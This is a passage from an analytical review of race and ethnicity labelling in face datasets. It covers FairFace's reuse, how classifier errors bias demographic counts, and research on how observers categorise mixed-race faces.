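*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* later tested parts of these findings on other images. Two people labelled the race or ethnicity of the same images, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.654 with each other and averaged 0.638 with the project's classifier. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from human judgement. These figures probably overstate human agreement, because the researchers used the classifier's labels to choose the images. The two people often disagreed about White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which fits the explanation that "White" has uncertain boundaries.

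The same project found more agreement about Black people than about Latinos. Its three labelling models all assigned the category suggested by the caption for 33.5% of the Black candidates but only 2.7% of the Latino ones. The keyword lists exaggerate this difference by putting Haiti, Jamaica and Barbados under Latino. A model that labelled a Jamaican sprinter Black would have been counted as disagreeing with the caption.

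In contrast, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) reports almost complete agreement between three classifiers. The researchers generated pictures from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and had FairFace's model, CLIP and DeepFace label 1,832 of the faces. Agreement on race was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. The prompts used only four racial categories, and the researchers had dropped Latino and Middle Eastern because classifiers often confuse them with other groups.

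This result is compatible with Khan and Fu's finding of high agreement about typical faces, because an image generator asked for a Black woman will usually draw someone who looks typical of the category. Classifiers that agree on generated faces may still disagree on photographs of real people, so generated faces alone are not enough to check an ethnicity classifier.

Researchers still use both RFW and BFW to test for bias. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes RFW as widely adopted, but reports correcting the labels of a few people whom RFW had placed in more than one ethnic group. Doubtful labels matter less for comparing two systems on the same dataset, since both are tested with the same labels, than for drawing conclusions about a whole population. When Wang and colleagues tested four commercial services on difficult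 pairs of photographs from RFW, the services correctly judged whether the pairs showed the same person 90.3% of the time for Caucasian faces and 81.9% for African faces. This is good evidence of an error gap for the kinds of people in RFW, but the gap for Ethiopians could be larger or smaller.

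## Why researchers adopt FairFace, and what errors they inherit

Researchers who need ethnicity categories often use FairFace's, although Khan and Fu found that categories with the same name can cover different people in different datasets. Some researchers test a system on FairFace's photographs and labels, and so accept its annotators' judgements. Others run the FairFace classifier on new images and count the faces in each group, which adds the classifier's own mistakes.

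### Reasons for reusing it

Using the same categories as earlier studies makes results easier to compare. OpenAI's CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP for bias using FairFace's categories to allow "comparisons to prior work". *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of bias in CLIP models, reuses text descriptions that earlier researchers had paired with FairFace.

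A ready-made classifier also saves researchers much of the labelling. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* used the FairFace classifier, citing the dataset's balance and the model's better results on non-White faces. Wei and colleagues, who audited eight image generators, chose it because it was widely used and had performed well on real and generated faces.

Wei and colleagues also cite *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) as evidence that the classifier's accuracy differs little between groups. That paper's comparison of classifiers concerns gender. FairFace's model recognised 99.8% of women and 100% of men on neutral faces from one generator. This is reassuring about its gender labels, but it doesn't show that its race labels are equally reliable for every group.

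Another attraction of *FairFace* is its Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the dataset, even commercially, if they give credit. Kärkkäinen and Joo present this as an advantage for both academic and commercial users. But the licence covers copyright, not whether the people in the photographs agreed to be labelled by race, so a European company would still have to check data protection law.

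Some researchers want more detail than four groups offer. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, especially valued FairFace's Middle Eastern group and its separation of East and Southeast Asians.

Using a published list of categories also saves researchers from inventing their own. Maluleke and colleagues started with FairFace's labels and repeated its account of where the groups came from, but they still had people relabel every image they analysed with their three condensed groups.

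### What four studies took from FairFace

The errors a study inherits depend on which parts of FairFace it uses. The table compares three of the studies above with *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), which tests face recognition as court evidence.

| Subject of the study | What FairFace supplied | Race groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Images, labels and group names | Seven, pooled into White and non-White for some results |
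| Portrayal of healthcare workers (2025) | Images and labels | Seven |
| Forensic face comparison (2026) | Images and labels | Seven |
| Image generators (2026) | Classifier | Merged into four |

Radford and colleagues called FairFace's categories reductive, said they did not mean to endorse them, and noted that FairFace leaves out entire large groups of people. They still used the categories, and in one experiment this helped them find an important disparity. They had CLIP classify faces using FairFace's group names and added labels such as "animal" and "criminal", and it gave a non-human label to about 14% of the Black faces and to less than 8% of the faces in every other group. Some of the race labels are surely wrong, but the finding doesn't depend on precise boundaries between groups.

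The paper's comparison with earlier work was less successful. It compares a version of CLIP that scored 92.8% for race on non-White faces with FairFace's own model, which scored 75.4%. It describes the FairFace model as using only two classes, White and non-White, but *FairFace* reports the 75.4% for four groups. CLIP's score is far above what later models have achieved with all seven groups, so it probably counts any non-White answer as correct. If so, mistaking an Indian face for a Black one was an error for FairFace's model but not for CLIP, and the two scores are not comparable even though they come from the same dataset.

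Siddiqui and colleagues used four models from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families to search FairFace for 33 healthcare jobs, with phrases such as "Photo of a dentist". For each phrase, they took the 100 images that each model matched most closely. On average across the models, 32.5% of the faces returned for "surgeon" were labeled Indian and 12.75% were labeled White.

The study measures bias as the distance from equal shares, or 14.3% for each of the seven races. But about 19% of FairFace's training images are of White faces, so a model that ignored race would probably return more than 14.3% White faces and appear slightly biased. If the searched images had the same mix as the training images, White faces were under-represented among the surgeons by about six percentage points, not the 1.5 points measured from equal shares.

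Equal shares are a reasonable baseline for testing whether a model favours some faces over others, but they do not show whether it misrepresents real surgeons, since no country's surgeons divide equally among FairFace's seven groups. A hospital would need to compare the results with its own applicants to find out whether the model would distort its recruitment.

Geradts used FairFace to check results from computer-generated faces against real ones. The study kept all seven race groups in its 65,351 photographs of adults, and counted false matches between people of the same race and gender. A commercial system already used in forensic work had a false match rate 2.5 times the median group's for Indian faces, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.2 times for East Asian faces and 0.3 times for White faces.

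FairFace has no names or identity numbers, so Geradts could not use it to test how often a system fails to match two photographs of the same person. He used BFW and RFW for that, although they have only four groups each. Two FairFace photographs might also show the same person, in which case a correct match would count as a false one, so Geradts removed pairs that looked suspiciously alike. With the original cut-off, the highest false-match rate of any group was 8.7 times the lowest. With a cut-off that removed fewer pairs, it was 15.7 times the lowest. A gap between groups is well supported, but its size depends heavily on how the researcher makes up for the missing identities.

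In the same study, Geradts also tried using a classifier trained on FairFace to divide LFW, an older collection of news photographs, into groups. The classifier was only 54% accurate on LFW, so Geradts did not use the results.

Wei and colleagues used FairFace's classifier to label 56,000 faces they had generated with prompts that asked for a happy person, a sad person and so on. They first tested the classifier on 739 portraits of real people and on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts had named a race.

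| Faces tested | Accuracy with five groups | Accuracy with four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real portraits | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Generated faces | 78.9% | 87.9% |

Because Latino and Indian faces had the worst results, Wei and colleagues put them with Middle Eastern faces in a group called "Others". This makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can't detect a generator that draws many Indian people and no Latinos, as they acknowledge. Their main text gives the classifier's race accuracy as 90%, but that is the result for real portraits, and their audit uses generated faces, for which the accuracy is lower.

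Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and the classifier scored 95.7% on generated images. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in image generators, merged only the two Asian groups. The classifier scored about 93% in its test but often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. A classifier can therefore be accurate overall but perform poorly on particular groups, which matters when the purpose is to count those groups.

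### How classifier errors distort a count

Suppose that a hypothetical classifier correctly labels 60% of Latino faces and wrongly labels 5% of all other faces Latino. In a set of 1,000 faces that includes 100 Latino faces, it labels 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 Latino, for a total of 105, or 10.5%. The total is nearly right, but about 43% of the faces in it are not Latino. If the set had no Latino faces, the classifier would still label 5% of the faces Latino.

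The general formula is:

observed = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Here p is the true share of Latino faces, r is the share of them that the classifier finds, and f is the share of other faces that it wrongly labels Latino. With the same invented rates, the reported share changes much less than the true one:

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 7.75% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 40% | 27% |

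The classifier's reported share of Latino faces matches the true share only at about 11%, where the number of Latino faces it misses equals the number of other faces it wrongly labels Latino. Below that, it reports too many Latino faces, and above it too few. An auditor could therefore conclude that a generator draws some Latino people when it draws none, or mistake a large increase in their number for a modest one.

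Anyone who knows both rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

p = (observed − f) ÷ (r − f) = (0.105 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10

This correction works badly when the classifier is poor. If r is the 24.7% that *FairFace* reports for Latino faces from outside the dataset, and f is still an invented 5%, a set with 10% Latino faces produces a reported share of about 7%. Working backwards from that 7% gives the right answer only if the auditor uses the correct f. Assuming an f of 4% would give an estimate of 14.5%, and assuming 6% would give 5.3%. The correction is much more stable for White faces, which the model recognised far more often.

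The false-positive rate, f, also depends on which other groups are in the pictures. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the classifier labels 20% of Middle Eastern faces Latino but only 1% of other non-Latino faces. Then f is about 2% if 5% of the non-Latino faces are Middle Eastern, and 10.5% if half are. A rate measured on a balanced dataset is therefore unreliable for a set with a different mix of people. An auditor can correct all the groups' shares together by using a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the classifier gives each label to faces from each group.

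Auditors can estimate the rates by having people label a random sample of the images. With about 800 non-Latino faces, they could estimate a false-positive rate of 5% to within roughly 1.5 percentage points. The corrected count would still depend on the ethnicity that labelers perceive.

According to *Fairness is in the details*, statistical tests usually ignore errors in predicted labels, so the paper proposes tests that account for them. Without such an adjustment, using more images makes a count look more precise but doesn't remove the classifier's bias. Given a million faces, none of them Latino, the invented classifier would still label 5% of them Latino, and that estimate would have a very narrow margin of error.

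Classifier errors can't explain every finding. In Wei and colleagues' study, the classifier labeled more than 80% of the faces from three of the generators as White, while the researchers put the White share of the world's population at about 11%. If a generator's true share were also 11%, the formula shows that the classifier would have to mislabel more than three-quarters of its non-White faces as White to reach 80%. When the researchers tested the classifier, it mislabeled no more than 2% of Asian faces as White. Their finding that these generators draw far too many White people is therefore convincing, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

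The wording of results can hide that the labels are predictions. In *MoLE*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 images from the prompt "A beautiful woman" and labelled them with DeepFace, another ready-made classifier. They report that about 51% of the individuals "identify as White", but the women do not exist, so the figure reflects only DeepFace's predictions. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* renames two of FairFace's groups "European-American" and "African-American". FairFace's model has no information about nationality, so a photograph of a Nigerian in Lagos could be labelled African-American.

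### Comparing counts from the same classifier

An audit that compares two sets of images can avoid part of the problem. If r and f are the same for both sets, the false positives partly cancel out:

difference in observed shares = (r − f) × difference in true shares

With the invented rates of 60% and 5%, a true increase of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.5 points, so the comparison would show the right direction but understate the size. Wei and colleagues make a similar argument for comparing faces from emotional prompts with faces from a neutral prompt.

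This depends on the classifier performing equally well in both sets, but the researchers' own tests suggest it did not. Among faces generated as White, it recognised 70% of the happy ones, 72% of the angry ones and 80% of the disgusted ones. Some of the misses may be errors by the generators, since a prompt for a White person may not produce a picture that looks like one.

Suppose that 80% of both the happy and the disgusted faces were really White. Ignoring false positives, the classifier would report 56% for the happy faces and 64% for the disgusted ones, a false difference of eight points. Wei and colleagues report that negative emotions make generators draw more White faces, but a classifier that misses more White faces in happy pictures would produce the same pattern. The classifier's low figure for happy faces is therefore a reason to suspect it, although Wei and colleagues take that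 figure as evidence that the classifier did not cause their result. Missed White faces could account for a gap of at most 10 points between happy and disgusted faces, so the result would still hold if the measured gap were much larger.

### Comparability or a good fit

An auditor who wants to compare a generator's output with a real population needs categories that also appear in the population figures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes its four categories (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino) from the US census. The researchers asked three generators for pictures of people with particular jobs, surnames or home towns in the United States, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the pictures into these categories or "Other", and compared the results with census data. With FairFace's seven groups, they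 would have needed separate census figures for Middle Eastern people, whom the census has counted as White.

A better list doesn't make the classifier accurate, and the formula applies to Gemini's labels too. Gemini also labels people by appearance, while the census uses the labels people report for themselves. A generator that drew Americans in the right proportions could still seem to draw too few Hispanic people, because many of them look White or Black to strangers.

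Wei and colleagues had a harder task because no worldwide statistics on race exist. They built a baseline from United Nations population figures by assigning most countries or regions to a single group. They counted Europe as White, sub-Saharan Africa as Black, and Latin America as part of "Others", with separate adjustments for mixed populations such as those of the United States and Canada. The baseline therefore puts Black Brazilians in "Others", while FairFace's classifier would probably label many of their faces Black. This mismatch hardly matters when 80% of a generator's faces are White, but it could when the generator is only a few points off the baseline.

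The case for using FairFace to keep results comparable is strongest when researchers test different systems on the same FairFace images with the same seven labels. A doubtful label then affects every system, and earlier results are useful for comparison only if the categories stay the same. The case is much weaker when two studies share only the classifier. Maluleke and colleagues use three groups, Wei and colleagues use four, and *Embedding Arithmetic* uses six. Readers can directly compare their results for Black and White faces, but for hardly any other group.

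Researchers can often define their own detailed groups and still use FairFace's broader ones for comparison. Geradts defined 18 ancestry groups for the generated faces, including Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean, which are useful distinctions in the Netherlands, where Geradts works and many people have family roots in former Dutch colonies. In simulated video, the commercial system's false-match rate was 2.5 times the average for Indonesian faces and twice the average for Afro-Caribbean ones. Geradts then matched the 18 groups to FairFace's to check the results against real photographs. On good-quality images, the groups ranked similarly by false matches, with a correlation of 0.75, although the margin of error was wide (0.36 to 0.93).

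This order makes sense because detailed groups are easy to merge, while splitting broad ones means labelling the faces again. A researcher who uses FairFace's classifier can likewise publish its seven-way prediction for every image alongside the merged results. Another team could then regroup the faces to match its own categories, although it would still need to know how often each prediction is wrong.

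## How observers label mixed-race faces

FairFace's labels cannot record that a person belongs to more than one group. Someone with a Black mother and a White father is therefore assigned to one group or left out of the dataset. Psychologists have studied in some detail how observers label such faces. Since 2020 they have published three portrait databases that include both the race each person reported and the guesses of hundreds of strangers.

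### Three definitions of mixed-race

A hypothetical student, Daniel, has a Black mother and a White father. He ticks only "Black" on forms, and strangers usually take him for Latino. Whether he counts as mixed-race depends on the definition. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, distinguish definitions based on ancestry, on self-identification and on how others see the person. Daniel is mixed-race by ancestry but not by the other two definitions.

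Ancestry is less objective than it sounds, because no biological test can settle which race an ancestor belonged to. People have to rely on what they know about how their forebears described themselves or how others treated them. A strict ancestry criterion would also count far more people as mixed-race than most Americans have in mind. *Arguing that Black is White* (Lewis, 2016) cites genetic research which found that more than 99% of African Americans have some European or Native American ancestry.

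Self-identification avoids this problem, but it can change over time and depends partly on appearance. According to *Predictors of Biracial adolescent racial self‐categorization when confronted with monoracist demographic forms*, people often adopt the identity others assign them.

Defining mixed race by how others see a person is closest to what face annotators do, but observers seldom agree. Ma and colleagues would consider it fairly high if an average of 60% of raters called a set of faces biracial, and in their own studies the figure has been as low as 20%. Appearance also reveals little about ancestry. *Estimating Genetic Ancestry Proportions from Faces* describes earlier research in which two health workers classified Brazilians' colour as Black, intermediate or White from their skin, hair, nose and lips. The three groups overlapped heavily in their share of African genetic ancestry.

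Many psychologists have taken the shortcut of studying faces that look racially ambiguous. In one study, 26 people sorted 500 faces as Black or White, and the researchers kept 40 on which the votes split evenly. Ma and colleagues point out that an even split may mean either that every rater was unsure or that half were certain the face was Black and half were certain it was White.

Facial ambiguity is also a poor guide to who is mixed-race. Chen, Norman and Nam (2020), in *Broadening the stimulus set*, photographed 110 people who reported mixed ancestry. On 28 of the 109 portraits with a neutral expression, at least 77% of raters chose the same race, and agreement on these 28 averaged 89%. Most raters labeled ten of these people Asian, seven White and six Black. A dataset creator who looked for mixed-race people by picking out ambiguous faces would miss all 28 and probably include many Latinos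 who report only one race.

A person's perceived race can also matter in law. If a restaurant manager assumes Daniel is Latino and refuses to hire him for that reason, the manager has discriminated by race, even though Daniel does not identify as Latino. Grilo (2026) reviewed US anti-discrimination laws and court documents and found that, of the federal laws examined, only those on hate crimes mentioned "perceived" or "Multiracial" in their text or guidelines. Most states protected perceived race only in their hate-crime laws. Court cases were less likely to succeed when the discrimination did not match the person's identity at all than when it matched fully or partly.

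This is a good reason to keep perceived labels even when self-reported ones are available. A company that tested hiring software only on self-reported groups would count Daniel as Black, and might not notice that the software rejected people who look Latino. Grilo's study cites a 276% rise in the multiracial population between 2010 and 2020. Most of that rise probably came from changes in census coding, but the study's legal findings don't depend on the figure.

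### What raters saw in three databases

| Database | People photographed | Raters | How raters gave a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database, multiracial expansion (2020) | 88 | 499 | One answer from six, including "Biracial or Multiracial" |
| American Multiracial Faces Database (2020) | 110 | 2,123 | One answer, plus ratings of how typical the face was of six groups |
| Hawai‘i Face Database (2024) | 140, of whom 36 were multiracial | 496 | As many races as they liked, plus a separate question about "Multiracial" |

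The original Chicago Face Database has portraits of 597 people who each identified with a single race. To expand it, Ma and colleagues recruited people in the Los Angeles area, asked about their parents' races, and turned away anyone who did not report a mixed background. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and sat at the same distance from the camera. Each Mechanical Turk worker then judged ten faces, giving about 57 judgements per face.

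On average, observers labelled a face Latino in 25.6% of judgements, Black in 20.9%, Asian in 20.7% and White in 19.1%. They chose "Biracial or Multiracial" in only 10.3%, although the option was available and everyone in the set had reported mixed ancestry. Some of the other answers were reasonable, since a person with one Asian parent is Asian in a sense. Most of the 88 people reported both Asian and European ancestry, so a set with more Black–White people would have produced different averages.

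Most of the faces in the American Multiracial Faces Database, created by Chen and colleagues, looked plausibly multiracial to raters, who still preferred another label when they could choose only one. The 110 people photographed were student volunteers who ticked every group in their heritage. About 33% reported Asian and White, 22% Latinx and White, and 5% Black and White. Among the 81 portraits that divided the raters most, the most common single label was Latinx for 45, Asian for 14, White for 14 and Multiracial for three. But when the raters scored how typical each face was of each group, 87 of the 109 neutral portraits reached the midpoint of the scale for Multiracial.

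The observers' choices were far from random. People with heritage from a particular group looked more typical of that group than people without it. The researchers also compared the faces with those of single-race people in the original Chicago database.

| Heritage | Average share of raters choosing it for mixed-race people | Average share for single-race people |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 36% | 77% |
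| Black | 42% | 87% |
| White | 25% | 89% |
| Latinx | 43% | 50% |

The two columns come from different raters and photographs, so small differences mean little, but the gaps for Asian, Black and White heritage are too large to dismiss. There is hardly a gap for Latinx heritage because raters recognised only half of the single-race Latino faces. This is consistent with the FairFace model's difficulty with its Latino group.

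In *Hawai‘i face database*, Meyers, Garay and Pauker (2024) let 140 volunteers write their own race on a whiteboard. The researchers grouped the answers and counted 36 volunteers as multiracial, including 17 who were White and Asian. Raters ticked one or more races for a face, then said whether the person was multiracial. About half the raters were students in Hawai‘i, where mixed ancestry is common, and the rest were Mechanical Turk workers.

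They answered "multiracial" far more often than the Chicago raters did, in 58% of judgements of White–Asian people and 56% of judgements of other multiracial people. But they gave the same answer in 56% of judgements of Pacific Islanders, 50% for Hispanic or Latinx people, 44% for Southeast Asians and 34% for East Asians. The figure was low only for White people, at 13%. If every face received the same number of judgements, about two-thirds of the "multiracial" answers went to people the researchers had not classified as multiracial.

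Some of those answers may have been right by a different definition. Most Pacific Islanders in Hawai‘i have mixed ancestry, as Meyers and colleagues note, so a volunteer who wrote only "Native Hawaiian" could easily have had grandparents from several continents. The raters could not have known which part of that ancestry the person would write down.

### Hypodescent and competing explanations

Under slavery and segregation, American laws and courts generally treated people with both Black and White ancestry as Black. Anthropologists call this hypodescent, the practice of assigning a mixed-race person to the parent group with the lower social status. Its strictest form, the one-drop rule, classified anyone with a single Black ancestor as Black. If annotators still follow this practice, they will label most Black–White people as Black, and a dataset's White category will contain few people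 of mixed ancestry.

In *Black + White = Black*, Peery and Bodenhausen (2008) showed people in Illinois faces made by blending a portrait of a Black person with one of a White person. The participants quickly judged whether each face was Black or not Black and, separately, White or not White. According to Lewis, they called the blends Black 57.5% of the time and White 41.5% of the time. When they had learned that the person had a mixed background, the figures were 67.0% and 24.7%. Ho, Sidanius and colleagues found a similar tendency with descriptions of people who had one White parent and one minority parent, and it was stronger when the minority parent was Black than when that parent was Asian.

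Lewis objects that this reasoning is circular. Researchers use the low status of Black people to explain the labels, and then treat the labels as evidence of that status. Nearly all the raters in these studies lived in mostly White places, so they may have noticed the features that were unusual to them. If so, people who mostly know Black people should notice the White features instead.

Lewis showed 37 students in Britain the profile pictures of 100 mixed-race people from Facebook groups with names such as "Mixed race London". Nineteen of the students were White and knew few Black people. The other 18 were Black, had recently arrived from Africa and knew few White people. The White students classified 67% of the mixed-race faces as Black and 21% as White, while the Black students classified 25% as Black and 59% as White. Both groups labelled more than 90% of the faces of White Britons and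 Black Africans as expected, so they disagreed mainly about the mixed-race faces.

The result is hard to reconcile with a universal rule of hypodescent. It doesn't prove that familiarity was the cause, since the two groups of students also differed in nationality and in their own race. The White students called 76 of the 100 faces Black more often than White, and the Black students did so for only ten. Whatever the cause, if a dataset's creator had chosen between those two labels by majority vote, at least 66 faces would have received different labels from the two groups.

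Children show a similar pattern. Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023) describes research in which 215 children and their parents judged whether a multiracial face looked more like a Black or a White face. White children chose the Black face more often, Black children chose the White face more often, and biracial children were in between. Albuja, Muñoz and colleagues, who ran the study, call this tendency to put ambiguous people in a group other than one's own "ingroup overexclusion".

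Most of these experiments offered only Black and White as answers. Chen, Pauker and colleagues (2018), in *Black + White = Not White*, instead gave 41 students in California 24 photographs and asked them to sort the faces by race into as many groups as they liked. The students put 88% of the Black faces in a group they called Black and 92% of the White faces in one they called White. They scattered the eight Black–White faces much more widely:

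| Students' own label | Share of Black–White faces |
|---|---|
| Latino | 43% |
| Middle Eastern | 17% |
| Black | 10% |
| Other or unknown | 9% |
| Multiracial | 8% |
| White | 6% |
| Indian | 4% |
| Asian | 2% |

The researchers conclude that observers have a "minority bias", meaning that they mostly decide a mixed-race person is not White and then pick whichever minority seems to fit. In a further experiment, people ruled out White faster than they made any other decision about these faces. Hypodescent, by contrast, is a rule that applies when ancestry is known, and an observer with only a photograph doesn't know it.

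Eight faces is a small sample, and the results differed for women and men. Students labelled the women Black 21% of the time and White 4% of the time, but labelled the men Black 3% of the time and White 7%. Lewis's results also fit poorly with the minority bias, because the African students mostly called the faces White. The bias may be a better description of how people in the United States see race than of how people in general do.

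In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns*, Young, Sanchez and colleagues (2021) combined 55 results on hypodescent, the tendency to assign mixed-race people to their lower-status parent group. They report that the pattern varied with the gender of the person judged, whether raters saw a photograph or read about ancestry, and which answers raters could choose from. Tskhay and Rule (2015) likewise found that changing the list of answers changed how people categorised ambiguous faces. Omitting a Latino category from a taxonomy would therefore leave out Latinos and also lead raters to put many Black–White people in a different group.

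### Why blended faces are a poor substitute

Researchers can make an ambiguous face, called a morph, from two portraits. They mark matching points on both, such as the centres of the pupils and the corners of the mouth, and software averages the positions and colours. They can weight the average to produce a face that is, for instance, 16% one portrait and 84% the other. *Folk beliefs about genetic variation predict avoidance of biracial individuals* gives this exact control as the reason for using morphs, since researchers can't set the mixture in a photograph of a real person.

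Researchers came to rely mostly on computer-generated faces because they were convenient. Chen, Norman and Nam reviewed 48 articles on how people perceive multiracial faces and found 526 different faces, excluding one unusually large set that other researchers could not obtain. Computers had generated 84% of them, and about three-quarters were Black–White, though this is only one of several large mixed groups in the United States.

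In one morph study, observers most often labelled the faces near the middle of a Black–White series Hispanic, although neither source portrait showed a Hispanic person. In *Other Than the Sum* (Nicolas, Skinner and Dickter, 2019), observers described Black–White faces in their own words and also often answered Hispanic or Middle Eastern. California students gave the same answers for photographs of real people, so this finding at least is not an artefact of software producing unrealistic faces.

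Other objections to using morphs as mixed-race faces are more serious. Averaging removes blemishes and unusual features, so morphs look more attractive and more edited than ordinary portraits. If a researcher compares morphs with unedited photographs of single-race people, any difference could come from the editing. Ma and colleagues suggest comparing mixed-race morphs with morphs of two people of the same race, which many studies have not done. Children are also not averages of their parents. Lewis points out that a parent with black hair and one with blond hair will not always have a child with hair of an intermediate colour.

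Labels for morphs also can't be checked for accuracy, because a morph has no ancestry or identity. Raters who call one multiracial agree only with the researcher who designed it to look that way. Meyers and colleagues report that observers label morphs multiracial more often than they do real mixed-race people, and apply hypodescent more often to the real people. A developer who used morphs to fill a gap in a test set would therefore probably overestimate how easily annotators, or a classifier trained on their labels, can identify mixed-race people.

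### What a majority vote would do

To see what FairFace's two-out-of-three vote, with its one retry, can do to a mixed-race person, imagine one face for which each worker's chance of choosing a label equals the average share in the Chicago expansion. If p is the chance that a worker chooses a particular label, the chance that at least two of three choose it is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Label | Chance that one worker chooses it | Chance that at least two of three do |
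|---|---|---|
| Latino | 25.6% | 16.3% |
| Black | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Asian | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| White | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Biracial or multiracial | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Other | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Only one label can get at least two of the three workers' votes, so the chances in the last column can be added. They total about 51.5%. The first round therefore fails 48.5% of the time, and both rounds fail 0.485² of the time, or about 24%, so roughly one in four such faces would be dropped from the dataset.

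The vote also shrinks the smaller categories, so a "mixed" option that annotators seldom choose will appear on even fewer faces in the finished dataset. One worker in ten would call this face multiracial, but that label would win only about 6% of the votes that produce a result. Latino would win 32%, more than its share of individual answers.

FairFace offered no mixed option. If the workers who would have chosen "multiracial" or "other" had split among the remaining four groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the first round would succeed 63% of the time and the rule would discard about 14% of the faces. But FairFace's list had more than four groups. Workers inclined to answer "Asian" would have had to choose among East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and others might have chosen Middle Eastern. These extra options would split the vote further and raise the share of discarded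 faces.

These percentages are not estimates for the 88 people in the Chicago expansion. The invented face looks equally puzzling to everyone, whereas the real faces differ greatly from one another. The share of raters who answered "Black" averaged 20.9% across the real faces, with a standard deviation of 31.3 points, so many faces got hardly any such answers and some got a great many.

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate how often two raters would agree on a face. For each face, the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared shares of raters choosing each label. The average of a squared share is the squared average plus the squared standard deviation. Adding these up for the six labels, with a small correction for the limited number of raters, gives about 45% for the real faces, compared with 20% for the invented face. FairFace's rule would therefore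 have kept considerably more of the 88 people than the calculation for the invented face suggests, and it would mostly have excluded those who looked least like any single group.

### A mixed label, several labels or vote shares

The simplest change to a taxonomy is to add a "mixed" category, which would at least let annotators record that a face seems to belong to more than one group. The evidence from Chicago and Hawai‘i suggests that annotators would miss many mixed-race people and label many others as mixed, in proportions that depend on the wording of the question. *Are multiracial faces perceptually distinct?* found that observers can distinguish multiracial faces from others even though they rarely use the word, so the problem is not only a failure to see the difference. The category also comes to mind less readily than others. Chen and Hamilton (2012) found that people are less likely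 to label a Black–White face multiracial when they are distracted or short of time, and annotators who earn a few cents per picture are usually in a hurry.

Even a perfectly applied "mixed" label would hide differences in error rates between, for example, Black–White and Asian–White people. In the American Multiracial Faces Database, the overall error rate would mostly reflect results for people with Asian or Latino ancestry, and the 5% who are Black and White would barely affect it. Ma and colleagues cite health researchers who had the same problem and got better results when they separated mixed-race people by specific background.

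Allowing several labels per face records that a person is mixed-race. Someone can be labeled both Asian and White, and a tester can report error rates for each group with and without the people who belong to both. In a hypothetical test, software makes 16 errors on 800 people who are only White, nine on 150 who are only Asian, and two on 50 who are both. Including the people who are both changes the error rate for Asian people from 6% to 5.5%, and for White people from 2% to about 2.1%.

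| Who counts as a member | White error rate | Asian error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with that label alone | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points |
| Everyone with that label | 2.1% | 5.5% | 3.4 points |

Both gaps are valid, but a tester has to say which one is being reported, because the second counts 50 people twice. The larger difficulty is getting annotators to use more than one label. Lewis's students could have classified any face as both Black and White, but did so for only about 8% of the mixed-race faces. The Hawai‘i raters did better with the White–Asian volunteers, ticking White in an average of 52% of judgements and East Asian in 34%. Using several labels works best when the people photographed choose the labels themselves.

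For perceived labels, a dataset's creator can instead publish the share of raters who chose each category, as the Chicago database does. A face might be recorded as 50% Latino, 30% Black and 20% White. A tester who wants one label can use the category with the largest share. Testers can also leave out faces on which fewer than 80% of raters agree, to see whether the error gap remains, or divide each face's errors among the groups by share, so that half of the example face's errors count towards the Latino group. The shares do not measure ancestry, since a person whom half the raters call Latino may have no Latino ancestors.

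The share of annotators who choose a category is more precise when more of them vote. With 50 annotators, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With three, the only possible shares are zero, a third, two-thirds and one. Collecting 50 votes for each of FairFace's 108,501 images would have taken 5.4 million judgements, compared with about 326,000 in its first round of labelling. Shares also don't show who voted for what. A face that White annotators call Black and Black annotators call White would have the same even split as one that all annotators find ambiguous, so dataset creators should publish the annotators' backgrounds alongside the votes.

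Dataset creators can save money by asking more people only about the faces on which the first three labelers disagree. After its second round of labeling, the FairFace team had six labels for each of the hardest faces. It could have released all of them, including those for the faces it discarded, at almost no extra cost.

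## What datasets do with faces that fit no category

Annotators sometimes find that no category on the list fits a face. The dataset's creators can force a choice, discard the photograph, or put the face in a residual category such as "other" or "undetermined". UTKFace has a class called "Others". The annotator of WIDER-FAIR used "other" and "undetermined" to mark photographs for removal.

### Four reasons for a residual label

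| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacks the person's group | A Native American woman, where the only groups are Asian, Black, Indian and White | Adding the group, or noting which group it is |
| The person belongs to several groups | A man with a Black mother and a White father | Allowing several labels |
| Annotators disagree | Nadia, whom strangers take for Indian, Latina or Middle Eastern | Publishing the votes |
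| The image is poor | A blurred face at the back of a crowd | Recording image quality separately |

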